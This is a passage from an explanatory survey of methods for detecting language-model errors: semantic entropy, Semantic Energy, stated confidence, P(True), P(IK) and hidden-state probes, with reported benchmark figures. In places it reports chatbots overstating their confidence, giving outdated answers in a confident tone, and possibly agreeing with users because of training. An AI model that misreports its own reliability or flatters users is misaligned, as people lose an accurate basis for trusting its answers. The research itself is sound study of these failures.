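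The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other answers share at most 0.05. With two possible meanings, the entropy then cannot exceed 0.20, so a single sample already narrows the estimate to a small range. The program keeps sampling until the variance of its estimate is small enough, so it draws more samples for difficult questions. Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% of the samples on average. Their method needs a small set of training questions to estimate how many meanings to expect. It still estimates semantic entropy, so it can detect only the same errors as the original method. Another way to reduce sampling is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of one answer.

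### Comparisons by other researchers

A method often does best in the paper that introduces it. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) made comparisons easier by putting many detection methods into one Python library. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) used an extended version of the library to compare more than two dozen methods on question answering, translation and summarization. The researchers who developed semantic entropy were not involved, but the comparison includes some methods that Vashurin's team created.

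They measured performance by the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. As a system rejects its most doubtful answers, the average quality of the remaining ones should rise. PRR compares this improvement with the best possible one:

PRR = (AUC_method − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random),

where AUC is the area under the curve of average quality against the share rejected. Random rejection scores 0, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a method that is worse than random gets a negative score. The table below combines results for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, grouped by the length of the answer. Word overlap measures how many words the samples share. DegMat uses an NLI model to compare every pair of samples and combines the results into one number, without forming groups.

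| Length in characters | Probability of the whole answer | Semantic entropy | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

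For answers of up to six characters, the probability of the whole answer did better than semantic entropy and required no extra samples. This makes sense for a multiple-choice letter, because the share of samples answering "B" is only an estimate of the model's probability for "B". Semantic entropy did better from 25 characters upward, where there are more ways to word an answer. The table doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the task, because the shortest answers are mostly multiple-choice letters, while the long ones include translations, summaries and worked arithmetic.

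Semantic entropy did no better than plain word overlap in any of the seven groups. Comparing samples clearly helped on longer answers, but sorting them into strict clusters by meaning apparently added little. DegMat, which also uses entailment but keeps degrees of similarity, did as well as semantic entropy on the shortest answers and better on all the others.

Later results for semantic entropy have mostly been lower than those in the *Nature* study. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77 on English and Chinese trivia with two newer models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B. In the 2026 comparison by Villani and colleagues, the leading sampling methods had medians of only about 0.65 to 0.67. These tests used different models, questions and prompts, so they don't show that semantic entropy has become less effective over time. But a developer probably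 shouldn't expect semantic entropy to reach 0.79 on a new task without testing it there.

### When every sample contains the same error

The main limit of all these methods is that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer in ten out of ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. More samples or better grouping can't help, because every answer will still be Sydney.

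Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. Their results allow a rough estimate of this error rate for each model and dataset, because a score that is the same for every question has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of right answers. By this calculation, Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 44% of its unanimous answers to the Chinese questions and 25% of those to the English ones. For ERNIE, the figures were about 23% and 14%.

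Ma and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Semantic Energy, which uses the model's raw scores for tokens, called logits, instead of their probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size. For example, with two possible tokens at a temperature of 1, scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 25 and 23. Ma and colleagues argue that the size is informative because logits tend to be higher on material similar to the training data. Their method samples and groups answers as before, then computes

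U = −(1/n) Σ_{s in c} (1/T_s) Σ_t z_t,

where n is the number of samples, c is the group containing the answer, T_s is the number of tokens in answer s, and z_t is the logit of the token written at position t. A lower value means that the answer is more likely to be right.

On the unanimous answers, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC is exactly 0.50. Semantic Energy reached 0.67 and 0.62 with Qwen3-8B and 0.59 and 0.66 with ERNIE. The logits therefore contain some information that agreement doesn't capture, but not enough to separate right from wrong answers reliably. Over all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. The method also needs raw logits. Log-probabilities don't preserve the logits' overall size, so users of most commercial models can't compute Semantic Energy from what the API returns.

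A related problem arises within long answers. Suppose a model writing a biography invents the claim that its subject was born in Vienna. It may then add that she went to school there, and new samples of this second claim will tend to agree with it because Vienna is already in the text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy misses such follow-on errors. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti then compared the first unsupported claim in a run of errors with the unsupported claims directly after it.

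Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which were also far more numerous (10,900 against 2,858). It fell from 0.365 to 0.264 nats with the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 with the largest. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore be more likely to catch the first error than the ones that follow from it. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies may have this problem, because it shows the model the text written so far when asking for new answers.

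Chakrabarti's explanation is that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities. Once the model has written a false claim, its uncertainty about the next words quickly returns to normal, even though a stronger model would still assign those words very different probabilities. That difference can't be detected from the weaker model's samples. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors need information from outside the model.

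However, the experiment doesn't show how much worse detection becomes, because it reports semantic entropy only for unsupported claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, because the earlier text makes them easier to predict, the method could still assign higher entropy to false claims than to true ones. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to future work. The experiment also concerns errors that build on one another within an answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives the same wrong answer to a fresh question.

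### When several answers are valid

High entropy can also mislead. A model asked to name a moon of Jupiter might answer Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto equally often. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, well above the 0.80 for the model that was unsure of Australia's capital. Yet every answer is right, so the model has no reason to abstain. An ambiguous question, such as the one about the NCAA tournament, can raise entropy in the same way, but the model should abstain on that one.

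Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it would remain even with full knowledge. Ma and colleagues describe semantic entropy as measuring only aleatoric uncertainty. That seems too strong, since the birthday answers vary because the model lacks knowledge of the date. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't distinguish the two, so high semantic entropy could come from either.

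Chakrabarti cites a 2024 method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues that tries to separate them by iterated prompting. The program puts one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks the question again. If the prompt mentions that one answer is Europa, a model that knows Jupiter's moons should still name the others about as often as before. If the prompt mentions that one answer to the birthday question is 3 July, a model that doesn't know the date is more likely to repeat it. The method treats this dependence on the earlier answer as a sign of ignorance and measures it by mutual information:

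I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) ln[p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))],

where Y₁ is the earlier answer and Y₂ is the new one. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats whether or not both answers are valid. If the new answer doesn't depend on the earlier one, the mutual information is 0. If the model always copies the earlier answer, the mutual information is 0.69.

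Dependence could have other causes, though. A model might repeat an answer because training has made it more likely to agree with the user, or avoid an answer because the prompt has already mentioned it. Iterated prompting can't detect consistent errors either, because a model that answers "Sydney" whatever the prompt contains has a mutual information of 0. It also misses a false premise if the model gives the same publication date for Orwell's *Tom Sawyer* every time.

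## Asking the model how sure it is

A detector can also ask the model directly how sure it is. The table shows three ways of doing this with a question about the capital of Australia.

| Method | What the model receives | What the detector reads |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The question, with an instruction to give an answer and the probability that it is right | The number or phrase in the reply, such as "Canberra, 85%" |
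| P(True) | The question, the proposed answer "Canberra", and the options "True" and "False" | The probability the model gives to "True" |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The question alone | A prediction, from an added output, of the probability that the model will answer correctly |

Verbalized confidence works with any chatbot, because it needs only the text of the reply. P(True) needs token probabilities, or enough repeated replies to estimate them. P(IK) requires training the model to make the prediction first.

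### A stated number or phrase

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They measured how often GPT-3 got each type of question right and used that rate to label about 10,000 of its answers. For instance, if GPT-3 solved 44% of subtractions of a certain size, they labeled each of its answers to those subtractions 44%, even the wrong ones.

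Lin and colleagues scored the results by mean squared error, also known as the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − c_i)²,

where p_i is the confidence in answer i, and c_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. The score depends both on calibration and on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction. On new questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the probability of the answer's tokens (lower is better). Token probability is a poor guide on these questions because the model can divide its probability among many correct answers. On multiplication and division, however, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 compared with 0.155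 for stated confidence. Using the same confidence for every question, chosen to fit the training questions, scored 0.153, so the model gained nothing on multiplication and division by varying its confidence.

Later chatbots could state a usable number without this training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five of them for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. They compared this number with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. In another version, the chatbot chose a phrase from a list ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the chatbot's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen the same phrase. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions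 that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| A phrase, converted by the survey | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| A phrase, converted by past accuracy | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

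Asking the model for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first didn't help. Chatbots also varied in how well they could state their confidence. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated confidence had a larger calibration error (0.27) than its agreement between samples (0.22).

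The ranking of answers improved less than the calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where 1 is best. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, a single stated probability scored 0.94 and agreement between samples scored 0.95. On TruthfulQA, the stated probability scored 0.62 and agreement only 0.46. Agreement can't reveal a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, but GPT-4 stated markedly lower confidence on the TruthfulQA questions, possibly because it identified them as the sort people get wrong.

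Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got worse results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models on mathematics, logic, law, ethics and common sense. With a simple prompt, the models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, almost exactly chance, and 0.63 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 worked through school mathematics problems step by step, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration error was only 0.064, but the scores couldn't help identify the mistakes because they were the same for right and wrong answers.

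Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between a model's answers was a better guide to correctness than its stated confidence. On five datasets, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.56, while agreement between five such answers reached 0.73. The difference was largest on school mathematics, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.93. Agreement probably works especially well in arithmetic because a slip in the working tends to produce a different wrong number each time. These results don't necessarily contradict Tian and colleagues, whose main result concerned calibration on short factual questions.

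Another method combines the two signals by weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence. With GPT-4, this gave a higher AUROC than agreement alone on five of six datasets, but its AUROC was only 0.41 on school mathematics, and both methods averaged 0.67.

No single prompt was always best. On GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from showing the model its answer in a new chat and asking how likely that answer was to be correct. With P(True), the model also judges an answer after writing it.

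### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced both P(True) and P(IK). They worked at Anthropic with four models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. They first found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose it too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues therefore asked about one answer at a time. The prompt gives a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the detector reads the probability of "(A)":

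P(True) = P("(A)" | question, proposed answer, options).

The model can word the same answer in many ways, but it marks that answer true or false with a single letter, so wording should affect P(True) less than it affects the probability of the whole answer.

Kadavath and colleagues asked a model to judge its own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing words in stories, mathematics problems and Python programming tasks. Without worked examples from the same task, P(True), the probability the model gave that an answer was correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, it was reasonably well calibrated, but the examples did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones.

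Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one improved P(True). In one example, the question asks for the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model must judge whether Monroe is right. Seeing Jefferson twice may make it doubt Monroe, so the prompt supplies some of the information that a consistency check would use. The samples helped on all the short-answer tasks but less on programs and mathematics problems, where each answer is long. Generating them also takes more computation, and if all five give the same wrong answer, they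 might only strengthen the model's mistake.

P(True) improved with model size in almost all cases. Answers that scored above 0.5 were more accurate than the model's answers as a whole, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, though their largest model had only 52 billion parameters.

Later tests have given mixed results. P(True) did worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 *Nature* study. In the comparison by Villani's team, it worked with GPT-4o-mini but not with small Llama models, which fits the trend with model size. Post-training may also matter. Tian and colleagues tested the post-trained model behind ChatGPT on TriviaQA and found a calibration error of 0.16 for P(True), against 0.07 for a probability the model stated. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that their methods might work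 less well on fine-tuned models.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct, so the model has to write an answer first. P(IK) is its estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. A system could use P(IK) to decide whether to search the web or pass the question to a person before the model generates an answer.

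To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1 and used the share that were right as the target. If 20 of the 30 were right, for example, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that computes a score from the hidden state at the end of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. They also tried asking in words, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this version would adapt better to new tasks with a few examples, but saw no major gain in early experiments.

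The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested two versions of it on other tasks, one trained on trivia alone and the other on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. Neither version was trained on the mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest.

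| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

P(IK) therefore transferred much better to some new tasks than to others, and it generally transferred better in larger models. Calibration worsened more than ranking, and the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident on new tasks. It gave low scores to almost every question in the missing-word task, so a system using a threshold chosen on trivia would decline many questions that the model could answer.

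The score did respond sensibly to extra information. The model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the score rose to 78%, although the training had used no such articles. Good hints also raised P(IK) on mathematics problems. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

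P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it could answer and 0.41 on those only model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. P(IK) therefore reflects some information about the particular model, but these differences are small. The researchers also trained both models to predict which questions B could answer. B reached an AUROC of 0.87 and A reached 0.85. When both were trained to predict which questions A could answer, the two did equally well.

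A model can also answer correctly by luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. Random guesses would be right about 75% of the time, so a P(IK) of 0.75 wouldn't show that the model knows what a composite number is.

### Stated confidence in 2026

More capable models still tend to overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study of commercial models, fixing their plan before they collected the data. The models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, gave more nuanced estimates.

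Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline. A fairly accurate model can score this badly by overstating its confidence. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 95%, its Brier score is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. Always stating 70% would give 0.21.

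Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, provides a more extreme test. Scale AI, a company that publishes a leaderboard for it, asks for the model's confidence and reports the root-mean-square calibration error:

E_RMS = √(Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × (acc(B_m) − conf(B_m))²).

The symbols mean the same as in the expected calibration error. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures for 18 February 2026, which the table gives in percent. The last column, the sum of the other two, is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence, because that average can't exceed the accuracy by more than the root-mean-square error.

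| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4 | 80 | 84 |

The most accurate models have much lower calibration errors, but the limits in the last column don't fall as accuracy rises. If the models' average confidence is close to these limits, calibration improved mostly because the models answered more questions correctly, while their stated confidence changed little. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower calibration error than Gemini despite answering fewer questions correctly, so its stated confidence must have been lower on average or better matched to its accuracy.

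These figures are weak evidence about easier questions, because Michael and colleagues found the most overconfidence on hard tasks. Errors in the answer key may also inflate the figures. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gave the true answer to a question whose key is wrong would count as overconfident. The scores also don't cover models released after February 2026.

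Most chatbot users probably judge confidence from tone and never ask for a percentage. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks. One of the report's five criteria for chatbots included communicating uncertainty. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, quotes Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, as saying that correct and outdated answers came in the same confident tone. His remark is a general impression and doesn't include how often the chatbots stated errors confidently.

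### Imitation or information

A model that states its confidence as a number may simply have learned which numbers people tend to write. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a language model how people talk about their confidence but not how reliable that confidence is. The clustering at 80%, 90% and 95% supports this argument because, as Xiong and colleagues note, people use similar numbers in the kind of text the models learn from. Stated confidence can be even less informative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

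But imitation can't explain all the results. Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to report its confidence with five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", instead of words from "lowest" to "highest". The names worked very slightly better, and GPT-3 couldn't have learned from human writing that "sam" means a particular level of confidence. It might still have learned a simple rule, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a predictor that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 clearly beat the predictor on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177, but only barely on questions with several right answers (0.290 against 0.297).

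This evidence comes from a model trained to report confidence, but an ordinary chatbot may have useful information that it doesn't report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the models' hidden states that gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy and another that corresponds to stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. Separate directions can still carry correlated information, so the stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Changing the hidden states so that stated confidence followed the internal estimate lowered calibration error in every model tested, which suggests that the models had a better estimate of their accuracy than the one they stated.

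Stated confidence may also contain information that token probabilities lack. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2026 finding that models compute their confidence while writing the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored values explained some of the variation in stated confidence that log-probabilities did not. But the same paper reports that entropy from a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

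It might help to train a model to state a confidence that matches the agreement between its own samples, which would also remove the need for sampling. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered experiment failed, and only a variant devised afterward had some success. Training can also reward calibrated statements directly. A developer who can't retrain the model can still correct its stated numbers using labelled questions, as Tian and colleagues did with confidence phrases. However, this correction can't identify the wrong answers if the model states the same confidence every time.

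## Reading hidden states for signs that the model does not know

A chatbot's hidden states may contain information about whether it knows an answer, even if it states 95% confidence every time. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states. A probe leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the hidden states, which users of open models have and users of commercial models generally don't.

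### How to build a probe

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. OPT-6.7b, a small open model from Facebook, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a question of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states. A linear probe usually takes only one of them as input.

Researchers often read the hidden state at the last token of the question. In most chatbots, a hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point, so this is the first one that can reflect the whole question, and it is available before the model writes anything. The hidden state at the last token of the answer also reflects what the model wrote. Early layers mainly represent individual words and the last layers mainly predict the next token, so middle layers often work best.

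Every training example also needs a label, which depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

| What to predict | Where the label comes from | Where researchers read the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | A table of facts | A layer between the middle and the last, as the model reads the statement |
| Whether repeated answers would vary | The semantic entropy of ten sampled answers | Last token of the question or of the answer |
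| Whether a passage answers the question | The dataset | First token of the reply, or the tokens just before it |
| Whether the model recognises a name | The model's score on facts about the person or thing | Last token of the name |

A linear probe usually turns the hidden state h into a probability with the logistic formula

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a b of −0.5. The sum would be 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each hidden state lies along it.

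Training chooses w and b to minimise

L = −Σ_i [y_i ln q_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − q_i)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y_i is the label of example i, either 0 or 1. The sum penalises confident wrong predictions, and the last term discourages large weights.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 800 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on those examples means very little. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set, choose the layer and the threshold on a validation set, and report results on a test set. If all three sets come from the same source, the probe may rely on topics or phrasings that they share, so a different dataset provides a harder and more informative test.

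Unlike P(IK), for which Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model, a probe can use only information that is already in the hidden states.

### Whether a statement is true

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a model needs some representation of truth to predict text well. For example, after a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", the next words are more likely to describe the claim as an old misconception. But the opening words of a sentence can lead a model to complete it falsely. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. A classifier might label the finished sentence false even though the model wrote it.

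To test this, they collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of the same table, which turned "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

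With OPT-6.7b, the classifier was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With Llama 2 7B, the average reached 83%. Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. Training the same classifier on representations from BERT, an older language model, also gave 54%, which suggests that the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true.

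The 71% figure is probably a slight overestimate because it comes from the best of five layers, and even 71% is too low for a system to rely on. A classifier can recover only the truths that the model itself represents.

### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

A developer may not have correct answers to users' questions, which makes it hard to label the model's replies as right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by predicting how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. For each training question, they generate one answer at low randomness and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1, compute the semantic entropy, and train a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. The trained probe needs only a single answer, or just the question.

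The cutoff γ between high and low is the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It minimises

Σ_{H_i ≤ γ} (H_i − mean_low)² + Σ_{H_i > γ} (H_i − mean_high)²,

where H_i is the entropy for question i, and each mean is the average of its group. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.3, the cutoff falls between 0.3 and 1.6.

Kossen and colleagues tested five models on trivia, reading comprehension, biomedical questions and real search queries. The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used the question alone. The researchers also used the same probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with accuracy probes, trained directly on whether answers were right.

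On the tasks used for training, the two types of probe did about equally well. The difference in average AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes to 0.020 in favour of the accuracy probes. On new tasks, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. An accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model handles well in the training data, which helps little on other tasks. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it.

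On new tasks, the entropy probes detected fewer of the errors than either semantic entropy itself or a version of P(True) that uses sampled answers, but those two methods require ten extra answers per question. The probes are trained on labels from semantic entropy, so like semantic entropy, they can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

### Whether a passage contains the answer

Answerability is easier to label than knowledge, because a researcher can supply a passage and check whether it contains the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether models represent answerability even when they invent an answer. They trained each probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply.

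The table gives results for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (NQ) and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The scores are F1, in percent:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, and recall R is the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags. The last row, calculated from the number of questions of each kind, shows what a system would score by flagging everything.

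| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to a plain prompt | 46 | 14 | 7 |
| Its reply when the prompt mentions that the question may be unanswerable | 92 | 84 | 67 |
| Probe on the first layer, plain prompt | 39 | 42 | 15 |
| Probe on the last layer, plain prompt | 90 | 87 | 78 |
| Flagging every question | 67 | 82 | 57 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered most of the questions it should have declined, but the last-layer probe could identify them. The first layer represents a token without its context, so the low scores there suggest that the information comes from processing the passage and question together. The results on SQuAD and MuSiQue are stronger evidence than the result on NQ, where flagging every question would score 82.

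A hint in the prompt did about as well as the probe on SQuAD and is much easier to use. But the hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by about 7% on average across the models and datasets, partly, it seems, because the models now declined to answer some of them.

A probe can find information that the model never uses in producing its reply. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore tested whether erasing the information changed Flan-UL2's replies. They applied a projection to the model's last-layer hidden state at the first token of the reply. The projection changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering answerability from them. On SQuAD, the F1 of the model's own replies fell from 50 to 31 after the erasure. When they instead accepted "unanswerable" if it appeared among the three candidate replies that the program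 was tracking, F1 fell from 65 to 33.

The model evidently used some of the erased information. But the share of answerable questions it answered exactly right also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the erasure affected more than the decision to decline. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

### A direction that makes models decline

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replace the trained weights with a simple difference between averages. At each layer, and at each of the few tokens between the question and the reply, they compute

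v = mean(h for unanswerable questions) − mean(h for answerable questions).

To choose among these candidates, they add each v to the hidden state at its own position and measure the effect on p, the probability that the model's next token is "un". This is the first token of "unanswerable", the word the prompt asks for when the passage lacks the answer. They keep the direction that gives the highest average of ln(p / (1 − p)). The score for a new question is h · v / ‖v‖, and the system flags the question if the score exceeds a threshold.

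Lavi and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using four sets of passages and questions. On the dataset that supplied the direction, the direction detected 84% of unanswerable questions with Llama and 82% with Gemma, while a logistic probe detected 87% and 86%. On other datasets, the probe's recall dropped by 30% on average and the direction's by 7%. The direction also had better overall F1 scores on three of the four datasets, but the probe did better on MuSiQue.

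Much of the direction's remaining loss in performance came from the threshold. Its scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on new data, but the best threshold changed. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset, the direction did almost as well as one computed from that dataset. Resetting the threshold requires labelled questions from the new source, which a developer may not have.

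They also examined 100 errors on SQuAD and NQ by hand. The direction caused 53 of them, but in 26 the dataset's label appeared to be wrong, so the method's true scores may be higher than those reported.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv / ‖v‖.

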